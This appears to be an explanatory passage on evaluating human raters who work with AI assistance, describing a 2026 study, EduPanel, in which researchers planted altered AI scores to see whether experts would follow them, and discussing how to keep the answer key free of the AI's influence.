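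Making raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce copying. *EduPanel* (2026) used this method and also tested whether experts notice bad advice. Twelve experts rated teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't say they had changed any scores.

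The planted errors work like gold items for advice, because the researchers know which scores a careful rater should reject. A developer could use the same method on ordinary raters and take the assistant away from those who follow the false scores. To test skill as well as attention, the errors would have to be realistic, such as a plausible argument for the wrong answer rather than a score that is obviously too high.

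The answer key should also be protected from the AI's influence. In *EduPanel*, a researcher set the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have made the AI look more accurate than it was. The researchers therefore also compared the ratings with the average of the scores the experts gave before seeing the AI's.
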